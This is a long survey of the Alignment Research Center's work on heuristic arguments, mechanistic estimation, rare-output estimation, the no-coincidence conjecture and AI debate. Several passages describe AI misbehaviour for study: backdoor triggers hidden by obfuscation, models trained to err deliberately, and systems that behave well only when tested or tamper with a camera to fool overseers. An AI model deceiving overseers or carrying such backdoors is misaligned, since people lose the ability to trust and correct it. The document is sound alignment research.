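They therefore proposed a separate test, based on quantities for which a heuristic estimate is already so convincing that a large revision would astonish experts. The number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶ is one. For each quantity X with accepted value μ, there should be a formal version π of the accepted argument such that

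G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π.

The estimator must reach the accepted value and stay there even when an opponent adds misleading arguments. A program could pass any fixed list of examples by storing the answers, so ARC planned to keep a large private set. This test was closer to a machine-checkable criterion than anything in the ELK report, but people would still have to choose the accepted answers and translate each informal argument into the estimator's language.

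As a simpler setting, they suggested Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and similar gates that turn a string of zeros and ones into a single output. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 on random inputs. In one small circuit, treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

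### Where the properties broke down

ARC's best candidate, cumulant propagation, works through a calculation one step at a time. It tracks cumulants, which are averages, covariances (measures of how two quantities vary together) and similar measures for larger groups of quantities. An argument lists which cumulants to track, and the algorithm treats the others as zero. It has every required property except respect for proofs, which it fails in an example with three quantities.

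Let X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1. Suppose the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, that of Y and Z is also 0.9, and nobody has computed that of X and Z. Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2·Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2·Cov(X, Z).

The algorithm sets the unknown covariance to zero and estimates −1.2 for the average of a square, which cannot be negative. Replacing every negative estimate of a square with zero would make the estimates consistent with the proof, but in its simple form this breaks linearity, and it also discards the information behind the estimate. It is better to infer the missing covariance from the other two, as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to +0.42. This works for pairs, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for the higher cumulants that avoided an exponential increase in computing time.

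They also had to drop another natural requirement, that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C can each be +1 or −1, and the first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who selects arguments to mislead can do this repeatedly. Letting two opponents take turns does not always help, because one side's arguments may move the estimate further. In one of their examples, a third of the terms in a sum are +2 and the rest are −1. Each argument for a high total can raise the estimate by 2, while each opposing argument can lower it by only 1, so the estimate grows without limit although the true sum is finite.

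Christiano and colleagues hoped that only badly behaved quantities had this problem. They wrote that if ordinary quantities had it too, their test would be impossible to pass and the whole project would be in question.

Running a circuit on a thousand random inputs and averaging the results also met the definition of a heuristic estimator, though ARC did not want it to. This method can be very accurate, but it does not show why the circuit behaves as it does, which anomaly detection needs. Requiring a deterministic algorithm doesn't exclude it, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs would work just as well. Christiano and colleagues distinguished deductive estimates, which follow from a circuit's structure, from inductive ones, which generalise from observed outputs, but they could not define the difference formally.

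### Measuring an explanation in bits

ARC therefore also needed a way to compare explanations. The 2022 paper gave a rough formula that took the logarithm of a phenomenon's estimated probability, given an explanation, and subtracted the explanation's length. This penalises checking every input, which proves a statement but doesn't explain why each case came out right. ARC thought the exact formula unreasonable, because length is a poor measure of how surprising an argument is.

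ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton wrote in June 2024, replaced length with a count of coincidences:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing as predicted. The first term counts how often the explanation happened to work for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon remains given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

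Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations, and without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
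| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is OR, which gives TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

When all these patterns are considered, one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. The best explanation in this case is also a proof, but Hilton did not expect that to hold in general, and discussed a separate experiment that shows why. Researchers had trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and constructed several proofs that its accuracy was above some minimum. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, because a proof must allow for the worst effect of every incidental interaction inside the network. ARC made a heuristic estimate for the same network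 by approximating those interactions, and came much closer to its true accuracy.

Surprise accounting gives ARC a criterion for what counts as an explanation. If a network has memorised its facts, a table of them is good enough unless another explanation has a lower total. But the totals depend on which alternatives are considered possible. The OR gate adds one bit because Hilton allowed only AND and OR. If all sixteen two-input gates were equally likely, the same observation would add four bits. ARC had no principled way to choose the alternatives, and the choice is much less obvious for a large network. The second term also requires a probability given the explanation, which the missing heuristic estimator was supposed to supply.

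### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger requirement for the estimator. It should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

They illustrated this by adding the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no other information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Before seeing any of the proofs, the estimator should not be able to predict whether the next one will raise or lower the estimate.

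The requirement became two formal properties. The simpler one, iterated estimation, compares a set of arguments Π with a smaller set Π′ drawn from it:

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

Given only the smaller set, an estimator's prediction of its estimate from the larger set should equal its current estimate. The other property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator also cannot predict its error from its estimate of another quantity.

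Both properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so a poor estimator can easily satisfy them. For example, a program could recognise an expression of the form G(Y | Π) and return its current estimate of Y, which would give it iterated estimation "by fiat". The properties are also hard to check, because any serious estimator will be a complicated algorithm and someone would have to work out what it estimates about its own output.

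Christiano and colleagues therefore tried measuring errors from the outside, over a distribution D of mathematical expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E_D[ (Y − f(Y)) · X ] = 0.

In words, its error has no correlation with X over the distribution. If X is the constant 1, this only requires the errors to average to zero, and an estimator that always returns the overall average passes. Adding more predictors makes the condition harder to satisfy and so more informative.

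The accuracy requirement soon became too hard to satisfy. One test case was estimating the expected product of several quantities that follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions. The researchers proved that, even for a small and simple set of predictors, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle, which computer scientists do not believe any fast algorithm can do. They conjectured that the same barrier applies to every accurate estimator, linear or not. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but they left the general case open. For a second problem, estimating a matrix quantity called the permanent, ordinary linear regression produced an estimator that was accurate for three chosen predictors.

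### Rare outputs as a task with a score

A further line of work did without a definition of argument altogether. In October 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) set out a task called low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a property C that a program can check, the task is to estimate efficiently

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ] for x drawn from D.

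Random sampling almost always misses a very rare output, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A method that used the model's structure might be able to. The 2022 paper had already given rare failures as one reason to want heuristic arguments.

The experiments used small transformer language models that always output their most likely next token, a word or piece of a word. The rare event was a particular token chosen in advance. To know the right answers, the researchers drew far more samples than the competing methods could use. They scored each estimate q against the true probability p with a loss that depends only on their ratio:

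loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores zero. One ten times too low scores about 6.7, and one ten times too high scores about 1.4.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two families of methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its activations, and estimates the token's probability from the tail of that distribution. Both did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling did best, even though it explains less than activation extrapolation, which is closer to a heuristic argument.

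*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) questions both the methods and the scoring used in earlier work. It examines whitening, which transforms a model's internal activity so that its components are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated components can still depend on one another, and a method that treats them as independent tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. The presumption of independence therefore fails measurably inside real language models. The paper also proposes a new family of scoring rules, because an underestimate may hide a real danger while an overestimate wastes an auditor's time.

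Low probability estimation is the only criterion from these years that a program could immediately apply to existing language models, but it is narrower than what ARC wanted. Developers can write a program that detects a particular token, but not one that detects every harmful act, and they can't write down the distribution of situations that a deployed model will encounter. ARC kept the comparison with sampling, which became the baseline in its later matching sampling principle.

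### Backdoors as a formal version of anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection had no agreed test either, so in 2022 ARC had suggested backdoors as a clean substitute. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Whoever inserts the backdoor knows the trigger, so they can easily tell whether a detector works. The detector is given the suspicious input and only has to recognise it as an attack. ARC expected this to be much easier than finding a backdoor in a model without being given the trigger.

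*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) turned this into a game. An attacker changes a function's output on a trigger input but leaves it the same almost everywhere else. A defender then receives the altered function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The defender could not win without some limit on the attacker, so the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

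If the players have unlimited computation, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it, or working out an unknown function in the class from examples. With realistic limits on computation, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible once the class is rich enough to allow obfuscation, which is rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it computes. The proof for general circuits relies on standard assumptions from cryptography.

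This is a problem for a detector that must work on every network, as ARC's worst-case standard requires. It may matter less for ordinarily trained networks, since ordinary training isn't designed to conceal anything. ARC also expected to have to build explanations alongside training, partly to account for any backdoors. An explanation built that way could use information that is hidden in the finished network.

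In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested many kinds of detector on real language models that make deliberate errors in certain contexts. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. A later list of ingredients for the Alignment Research Center's programme marks mechanistic anomaly detection as optional.

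### A hard problem or a small field

Progress may have been slow because few people were working on the problem. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, found little earlier work on formalising such estimates, and named Tao's 2012 blog post as perhaps the closest. Logicians had studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but mostly by learning from observed cases. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu thought there might be easy discoveries left to make because the topic had been neglected. All three, with two others, co-wrote the 2024 paper on predictable errors, which still described a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm.

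Adding researchers would not have removed some of the obstacles, because the #P-hardness result and the impossibility of defending against obfuscated backdoors are theorems that rule out particular criteria. Other failures were easy to find once someone had written a criterion down. Three variables were enough to produce a negative square, and one special rule in a program was enough to satisfy iterated estimation. More researchers, human or AI, could probably have found failures like these sooner. It is less clear that they would have found a criterion that survived, because each replacement gave up part of what ARC wanted or introduced a new difficulty.

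## 2025 to 2026: conjectures and tasks with measurable outcomes

In 2025 ARC put aside its attempt to define a heuristic argument and published two conjectures about what such arguments should make possible. The computational no-coincidence conjecture claims that whenever a circuit has a certain extremely improbable property, there is a reason that a program can check. The matching sampling principle claims that an algorithm can use a network's structure to predict its average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would. ARC could test this principle on one kind of network at a time. By 2026 it had clearly succeeded with networks whose weights are random, but had made much less progress on trained ones.

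### The no-coincidence conjecture

Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up 10% of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 made up 11%, they would expect to find out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalized this expectation into the principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, written by Eric Neyman for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in February 2025, proposes a formal version for circuits. ARC's plans depend on a similar belief about neural networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than one with random weights, and ARC hopes to find the explanation in the trained weights.

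The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit does too. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit "avoids zeros" if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

Take n = 2. The circuit then works on strings of six bits, and 16 of the possible inputs end in 00. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1/4 chance of ending in 00, so about four of the 16 should do so. The chance that none does is

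(3/4)^16 ≈ 0.01.

For larger n there are 2^(2n) inputs to consider, each with a chance of 2^(−n), and the chance that a circuit avoids zeros is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

This is less than one in 100 trillion for n = 5 and about 10^(−445) for n = 10.

Some circuits do avoid zeros, for reasons that are easy to see. A circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit that avoids zeros has some such reason. In full, it claims that there is an algorithm V that reads a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (no slower than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and has two properties:

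- For every circuit C that avoids zeros, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

To make "random" concrete, Neyman suggested n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three wires and is chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible possibilities.

The advice can be weaker than a proof, because V may accept some circuits that don't avoid zeros. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. The same kind of count gives it about a 1/e (37%) chance of avoiding zeros. Some of these circuits will avoid zeros for no further reason, so V has to accept them based on the untouched bits, and it will sometimes accept similar circuits that don't avoid zeros. Such an algorithm would verify heuristic arguments, which is close to what ARC had wanted from a heuristic estimator.

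Neyman described two earlier versions that failed. The first was about why a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit always give the same output, so this is no coincidence, and V wouldn't need advice because it could try a few random inputs. The second was about why a circuit with 2n input bits and n output bits never outputs all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer worked, because an output of all zeros may be too rare to find, but the circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Random reversible circuits do behave like random rearrangements of their inputs, if another conjecture is right. Neyman warned that a clever use of sampling might make the published version trivial too.

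The word "outrageous" also needed a limit, which ARC's Hilton tied to description length in a comment. Ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance, about ten should occur, and nobody should expect a special reason for each.

### What a proof or a refutation would look like

To prove the conjecture, someone would have to describe a particular V and show that it never misses a circuit that avoids zeros. ARC doubts that the standard axioms of mathematics allow such a proof, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit avoids zeros by chance. ARC still thinks people could find a V that probably works. They would trust V as they trust an unproved conjecture, because the argument for it is good and nobody can find a circuit on which it fails.

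To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that for every V that rejects 99% of random circuits, there is a circuit that avoids zeros but has no short advice that V accepts. Neyman pointed out in a comment that the refuter need not produce this circuit, which matters because anyone who could show that a particular circuit avoids zeros could presumably give a reason why it does.

Refuting the conjecture would also settle the famous question of whether P equals NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the same for "no". If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The published version is weaker, so it would also hold if NP = coNP. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which implies that P and NP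 differ too. It would be easier to attack the assumption that almost no random circuit avoids zeros. Hilton thinks this assumption very likely holds, and wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if it doesn't.

People outside ARC could use the statement as written. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson wrote a 2025 paper on wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture. It is less clear that the statement captures ARC's belief in explanations. V might work with advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure at all, in which case the conjecture would be true without supporting that belief. Neyman thought the conjecture was more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. ARC said it might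 lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false for a good reason.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC stated its other conjecture later in 2025, in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose developers want the average output of a network M with weights θ, where an output of 1 means a catastrophe and 0 means none. They could run the network on 1/ε² random inputs (10,000 inputs if ε is 0.01) and average the results. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the output.

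The matching sampling principle claims that a mechanistic estimate can do as well for the same computation. For every network architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant number of times longer than θ, such that for every ε:

1. G takes at most a constant number of times longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. On average, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling: E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ].
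3. G is mechanistic.

The input has two parts, a random context c and x. G receives c and has to estimate the average over x. ARC's first draft had no context, so π could just contain the answer. A short π can't include the answers for every possible context, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

Knowledge of structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is 10^(−18). Measuring that by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million are enough to measure the conditions separately and multiply the results.

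It is less obvious why a mechanistic method should never do worse than sampling. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits whose output ought to average 0.5 but actually averages about 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the difference arises because some gates share inputs, π can include that fact. If it is an accident and only ten of the input bits matter, π can list those bits, and G can try all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it can try those and assume the outputs for the rest average 0.5, which gives an error only slightly smaller than that of sampling. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general, although it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

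The principle guarantees that π exists, but developers also have to find it. ARC's version for trained networks, which it calls "train and explain", pairs every training algorithm T with an explaining algorithm E. Both use the same random choices, E's running time is at most a constant multiple of T's, and condition 2 averages over training runs as well. E would build up the explanation as training changes the weights. If this took as long as training, making a model would cost twice as much, which ARC calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

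*Competing with sampling* calls this goal more concrete than ARC's earlier ones because ARC previously had no benchmark for judging whether an estimate was good enough. Researchers can now compare an estimator with sampling, by experiment or by proof, and they are estimating a quantity that developers would want to know.

Condition 3 is still informal, so people have to decide whether a method meets it, whereas a program can measure running time and error. Suppose G has no useful explanation of a network with n input bits, tries 100 inputs, and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^n, which is almost zero for large n, because the 100 results alone don't justify assuming that the other inputs behave the same way. Without this condition, plain sampling would qualify, as with the heuristic estimators of 2022. The judgment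 about condition 3 matters less if an estimator beats sampling by a wide margin, because plain sampling could not have produced that result.

### Cumulant propagation through a random network

ARC started with problems in which the network or its equivalent is random and no explanation is needed. One was to estimate what share of all directions in space lie on the positive side of each of k random planes. ARC built up a polynomial approximation one plane at a time, and extended the approach to random logical formulas and to the permanents of random matrices. According to ARC's list of its posts, it later developed fairly general methods for problems of this kind. Its most detailed published result is about the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network:

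M(x) = W_(L+1) φ( W_L … φ( W_2 φ( W_1 x ) ) … )

Here x is a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width, each W is an n-by-n table of weights, and L is the number of hidden layers. Each layer computes n weighted sums and applies the function φ to each. The function φ is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Cumulant propagation, the method ARC had proposed in 2022, estimates the average output by following a description of the whole distribution of inputs through the layers. It never runs the network on any particular input. The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track: K = 1 tracks averages, K = 2 adds covariances, and K = 3 adds a three-way measure. The algorithm then works as follows:

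1. It starts with the inputs, which have independent normal distributions with average 0 and variance 1. All their other cumulants are zero.
2. At each table of weights, it updates the cumulants exactly. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, and similar rules hold for the higher orders.
3. At each φ, it approximates the function by a polynomial, chosen to fit best where the estimated average and variance place most of the values. It uses the polynomial to work out the cumulants after φ from those before it, and drops the smaller terms.
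4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer and returns the estimated average of the output.

For example, a network might have two independent standard normal inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons, which compute 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ before ReLU. Each sum has average 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so each neuron's average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If the output is twice the first neuron minus the second, its average is also about 0.40. This method is exact for one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the algorithm also needs the covariance of the two neurons, which is 0.96 before ReLU, and higher cumulants, because values that are never negative do not follow a bell curve.

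The basic method is not accurate enough because some of the terms it drops stay large in wide networks. Dropped terms for two different neurons shrink quickly as the width grows, since their covariance is around 1/√n, but those for a neuron paired with itself don't, because its variance stays large. ARC's new version handles the same-neuron terms separately by approximating powers of φ, such as its square, as well as φ itself. When K is odd, it also tracks a number that summarises the next order, which for K = 1 is the sum of all the variances.

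ARC reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it found these details only because it had refocused its research on outperforming sampling. In 2022 ARC had the same general algorithm, but no target that would show what was wrong with it.

### The results for wide networks, and the problem of depth

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm on networks with random weights. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, it needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², while sampling needs n²/ε², so the speed-up is proportional to the width n. The proof assumes that φ is a polynomial and that the required error is at most around 1/n². The result holds on average over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about a particular network.

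The experiments used ReLU, widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. To get reference values, Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, they compared the squared error of the best versions with that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Result at width 256 |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
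| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Sampling with evenly spread inputs was between 1 and 10 times better than ordinary sampling with random inputs. Without the corrections for single neurons and the extra number for odd K, the algorithm's error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

The algorithm gets worse with depth because each layer adds approximation errors to those from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. With K = 4, doubling the number of layers would raise this limit by a factor of 16. The relative error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. A wider network would restore the algorithm's advantage over sampling, but nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows with width, or when the width is fixed and the required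 error keeps shrinking.

The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer so that each neuron outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average a small probability. Given only enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller.

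The comparison favours the algorithm in one respect. Wu and colleagues count arithmetic operations, but leave out repeated ones that their program performs and a better program could avoid. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, though they think more programming work would fix this.

They also used the estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. They did this by lowering the estimated loss, without showing the student any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

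ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update an explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. In a trained network, a few higher-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track.

### AlgZoo and how large a trained network anyone has explained

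*AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026, presents a set of very small trained networks as test cases. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the longest on those that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second-largest.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. The smallest one that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. Its parameters can be set by hand so that the network gives the first position a score of x₁ − x₀ and the second a score of x₀ − x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the numbers in the order it reads them. The smaller number then always has the higher score. The trained network does almost this. In two of the six regions of its input space, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal to within about one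 part in 2,048. ARC calculated from this that the network should be wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC scores an explanation by comparing the estimate's squared error with that of sampling with the same amount of computation, and by using surprise accounting to judge whether the explanation is complete. For the 10-parameter network, checking signs and sizes adds 14 bits of surprise, comparing coefficients in four regions adds 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training put into the network, so ARC considers this network fully explained.

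| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | How far ARC got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full explanation, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, and "more-or-less" a full explanation |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

For the 10-parameter network, ARC went through the regions one by one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this soon becomes impossible. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. In the 432-parameter network, it found that some neurons track the largest number so far and others track the largest number with one position left out. This accounts for five of the 16 neurons. Most of the rest have many strong connections, and the approximations become less accurate as the neurons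 get more complicated.

ARC has set a public challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as sampling does, using the same amount of computation. An entrant can measure the error by adding random noise to the weights to create many similar networks, then averaging the error across them. ARC would regard a solution for most of the larger networks in the set as a major research breakthrough. A machine can check almost all of the success criterion, and someone who knows nothing about ARC's plans could work on the challenge. The programme is still far from its goal, since the largest trained network that ARC can more or less explain has 32 parameters and current language models have billions.

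### How well ARC has stated each part of its plan

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer describes what would have to work before developers could use this research to align a powerful model. They would watch training for new structure, turn it into advice, use the advice to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. The plan has five ingredients, and Winer is frank about how well ARC can state each one.

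| Ingredient | How well ARC could state it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Well: the matching sampling principle gives a separate problem for each kind of network, although "mechanistic" has no clear definition |
| Finding structure during training and turning it into advice | Poorly: ARC has many half-formed ideas and no non-trivial example that it fully understands |
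| Handling real data instead of random inputs | Partly: ARC has a series of bounded technical questions, but has spent little time on them |
| A target to align the model to | Poorly: this needs a mathematical function that scores outputs, and Winer calls it the most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Not yet as a mathematical conjecture |

Only the work on estimators is ready to hand to outsiders. Winer suggests asking one academic to extend it to transformers, another to work on Turing machines, and another to work on a problem from condensed matter physics. Each could use methods from their own field without following the rest of the plan. In 2026 ARC turned the estimation problem for random MLPs into a public contest. The questions about real data still require too much background to hand over, although Winer thinks ARC could change that with some work.

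The missing definition of "mechanistic" is a bigger problem for outsiders than for ARC, as another of Winer's examples shows. Suppose someone wants to know whether numbers below 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. They score each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and want to estimate the average score. They check 1,000 random numbers, and the scores total 20. A sampler divides the total by 1,000 and estimates 0.02. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the scores of the unchecked numbers cancel out, so it divides by 2^30 and estimates almost zero. Both methods can use the same random numbers and differ only in the final division, so a judge can't identify a mechanistic method by whether it draws samples.

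Real data makes the definition harder still, because developers can only find out how often people ask for homework help by observing them. Winer answers that developers may learn from samples of the world but not from samples of the model's behaviour, because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. Samples of the world don't have this problem unless someone has tampered with the data.

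### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its agenda. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) explains why, and ARC recommended his posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but his own estimate was much lower. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments that the plan had changed in several ways.

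Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data does, and the weights contain no deeper reason. Any explanation of the model has to include some facts like this without explaining them. But an explanation that also includes, as an unexplained fact, that the model behaves nicely whenever people test it is useless for alignment, and he saw no principled way to decide which regularities can go unexplained.

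The reply concedes that this was a real problem in 2025, when ARC expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For a chess program, ARC should be able to work out from the weights how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing a set of games. ARC accepts unexplained facts only about data from outside the system, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself.

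Another objection was that a search for explanations might use its limited computation on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looks for better explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain why the model deceives people. Matolcsi called solving this problem crucial and knew of no plan for doing so. The 2026 reply is that the problem has mostly gone away. Instead of looking for an explanation of one chosen fact, ARC now wants a single π, about as large as the model, that describes what training built into the weights. It leaves the unstructured details to the computation that G does for each question. The problem remains for outside data, because ARC still has to decide which facts about the world to include.

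Matolcsi also asked how an explanation drawn from a model's weights could cover tools outside the model. If a model succeeds because it uses a Python interpreter or the internet, an explanation of its success has to cover why those tools work. ARC had told him that the explanation need only contain what the model knows, but he never understood how that could explain the model's actual success and not just its beliefs. The researcher who replied proposed learning facts about the environment separately, by training on predictions of whatever affects the model's loss. He or she felt fairly good about this approach but said that ARC had given it less attention.

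He had a related concern about explanations that refer to goals. For example, people expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. If the vault's AI system is explained only as being competent and wanting the camera to show a diamond, the explanation fits both an honest system and one that tampers with the camera. The same problem arises when an AI system designs another one to do the job. ARC's researcher agreed with him on this point. ARC's methods would not guarantee that an aligned AI system builds aligned successors, and ARC would try to help AI researchers the same way it helps human researchers, by giving them good alignment techniques.

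These replies make the plan easier to test but also more ambitious. The researcher who wrote them acknowledges that they move the difficulty to the earlier steps, where ARC has to explain trained networks completely. AlgZoo already tests those steps. Its networks do exact tasks on random numbers, so they contain no facts about the outside world that an explanation could take as given. If ARC's current view is right, the 432-parameter network should have an explanation good enough to match sampling, and empirical regularities can't account for ARC's failure to find one.

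## 2018 to 2026: debate theory and published lists of open problems

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, who picks the winner. Its inventors hoped that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone could still tell which side was right. They defined success in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem. Debate therefore shows what can happen when researchers start with a formal criterion, whereas ARC found one only after years of work.

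### The 2018 claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the second half contains only two, so he challenges it, and Alice has to divide her three between 8–11 and 12–15. After two more divisions she is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that it isn't. For a range of 2^100 numbers, about a hundred divisions are enough, and the judge only has to check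 the addition and test one number.

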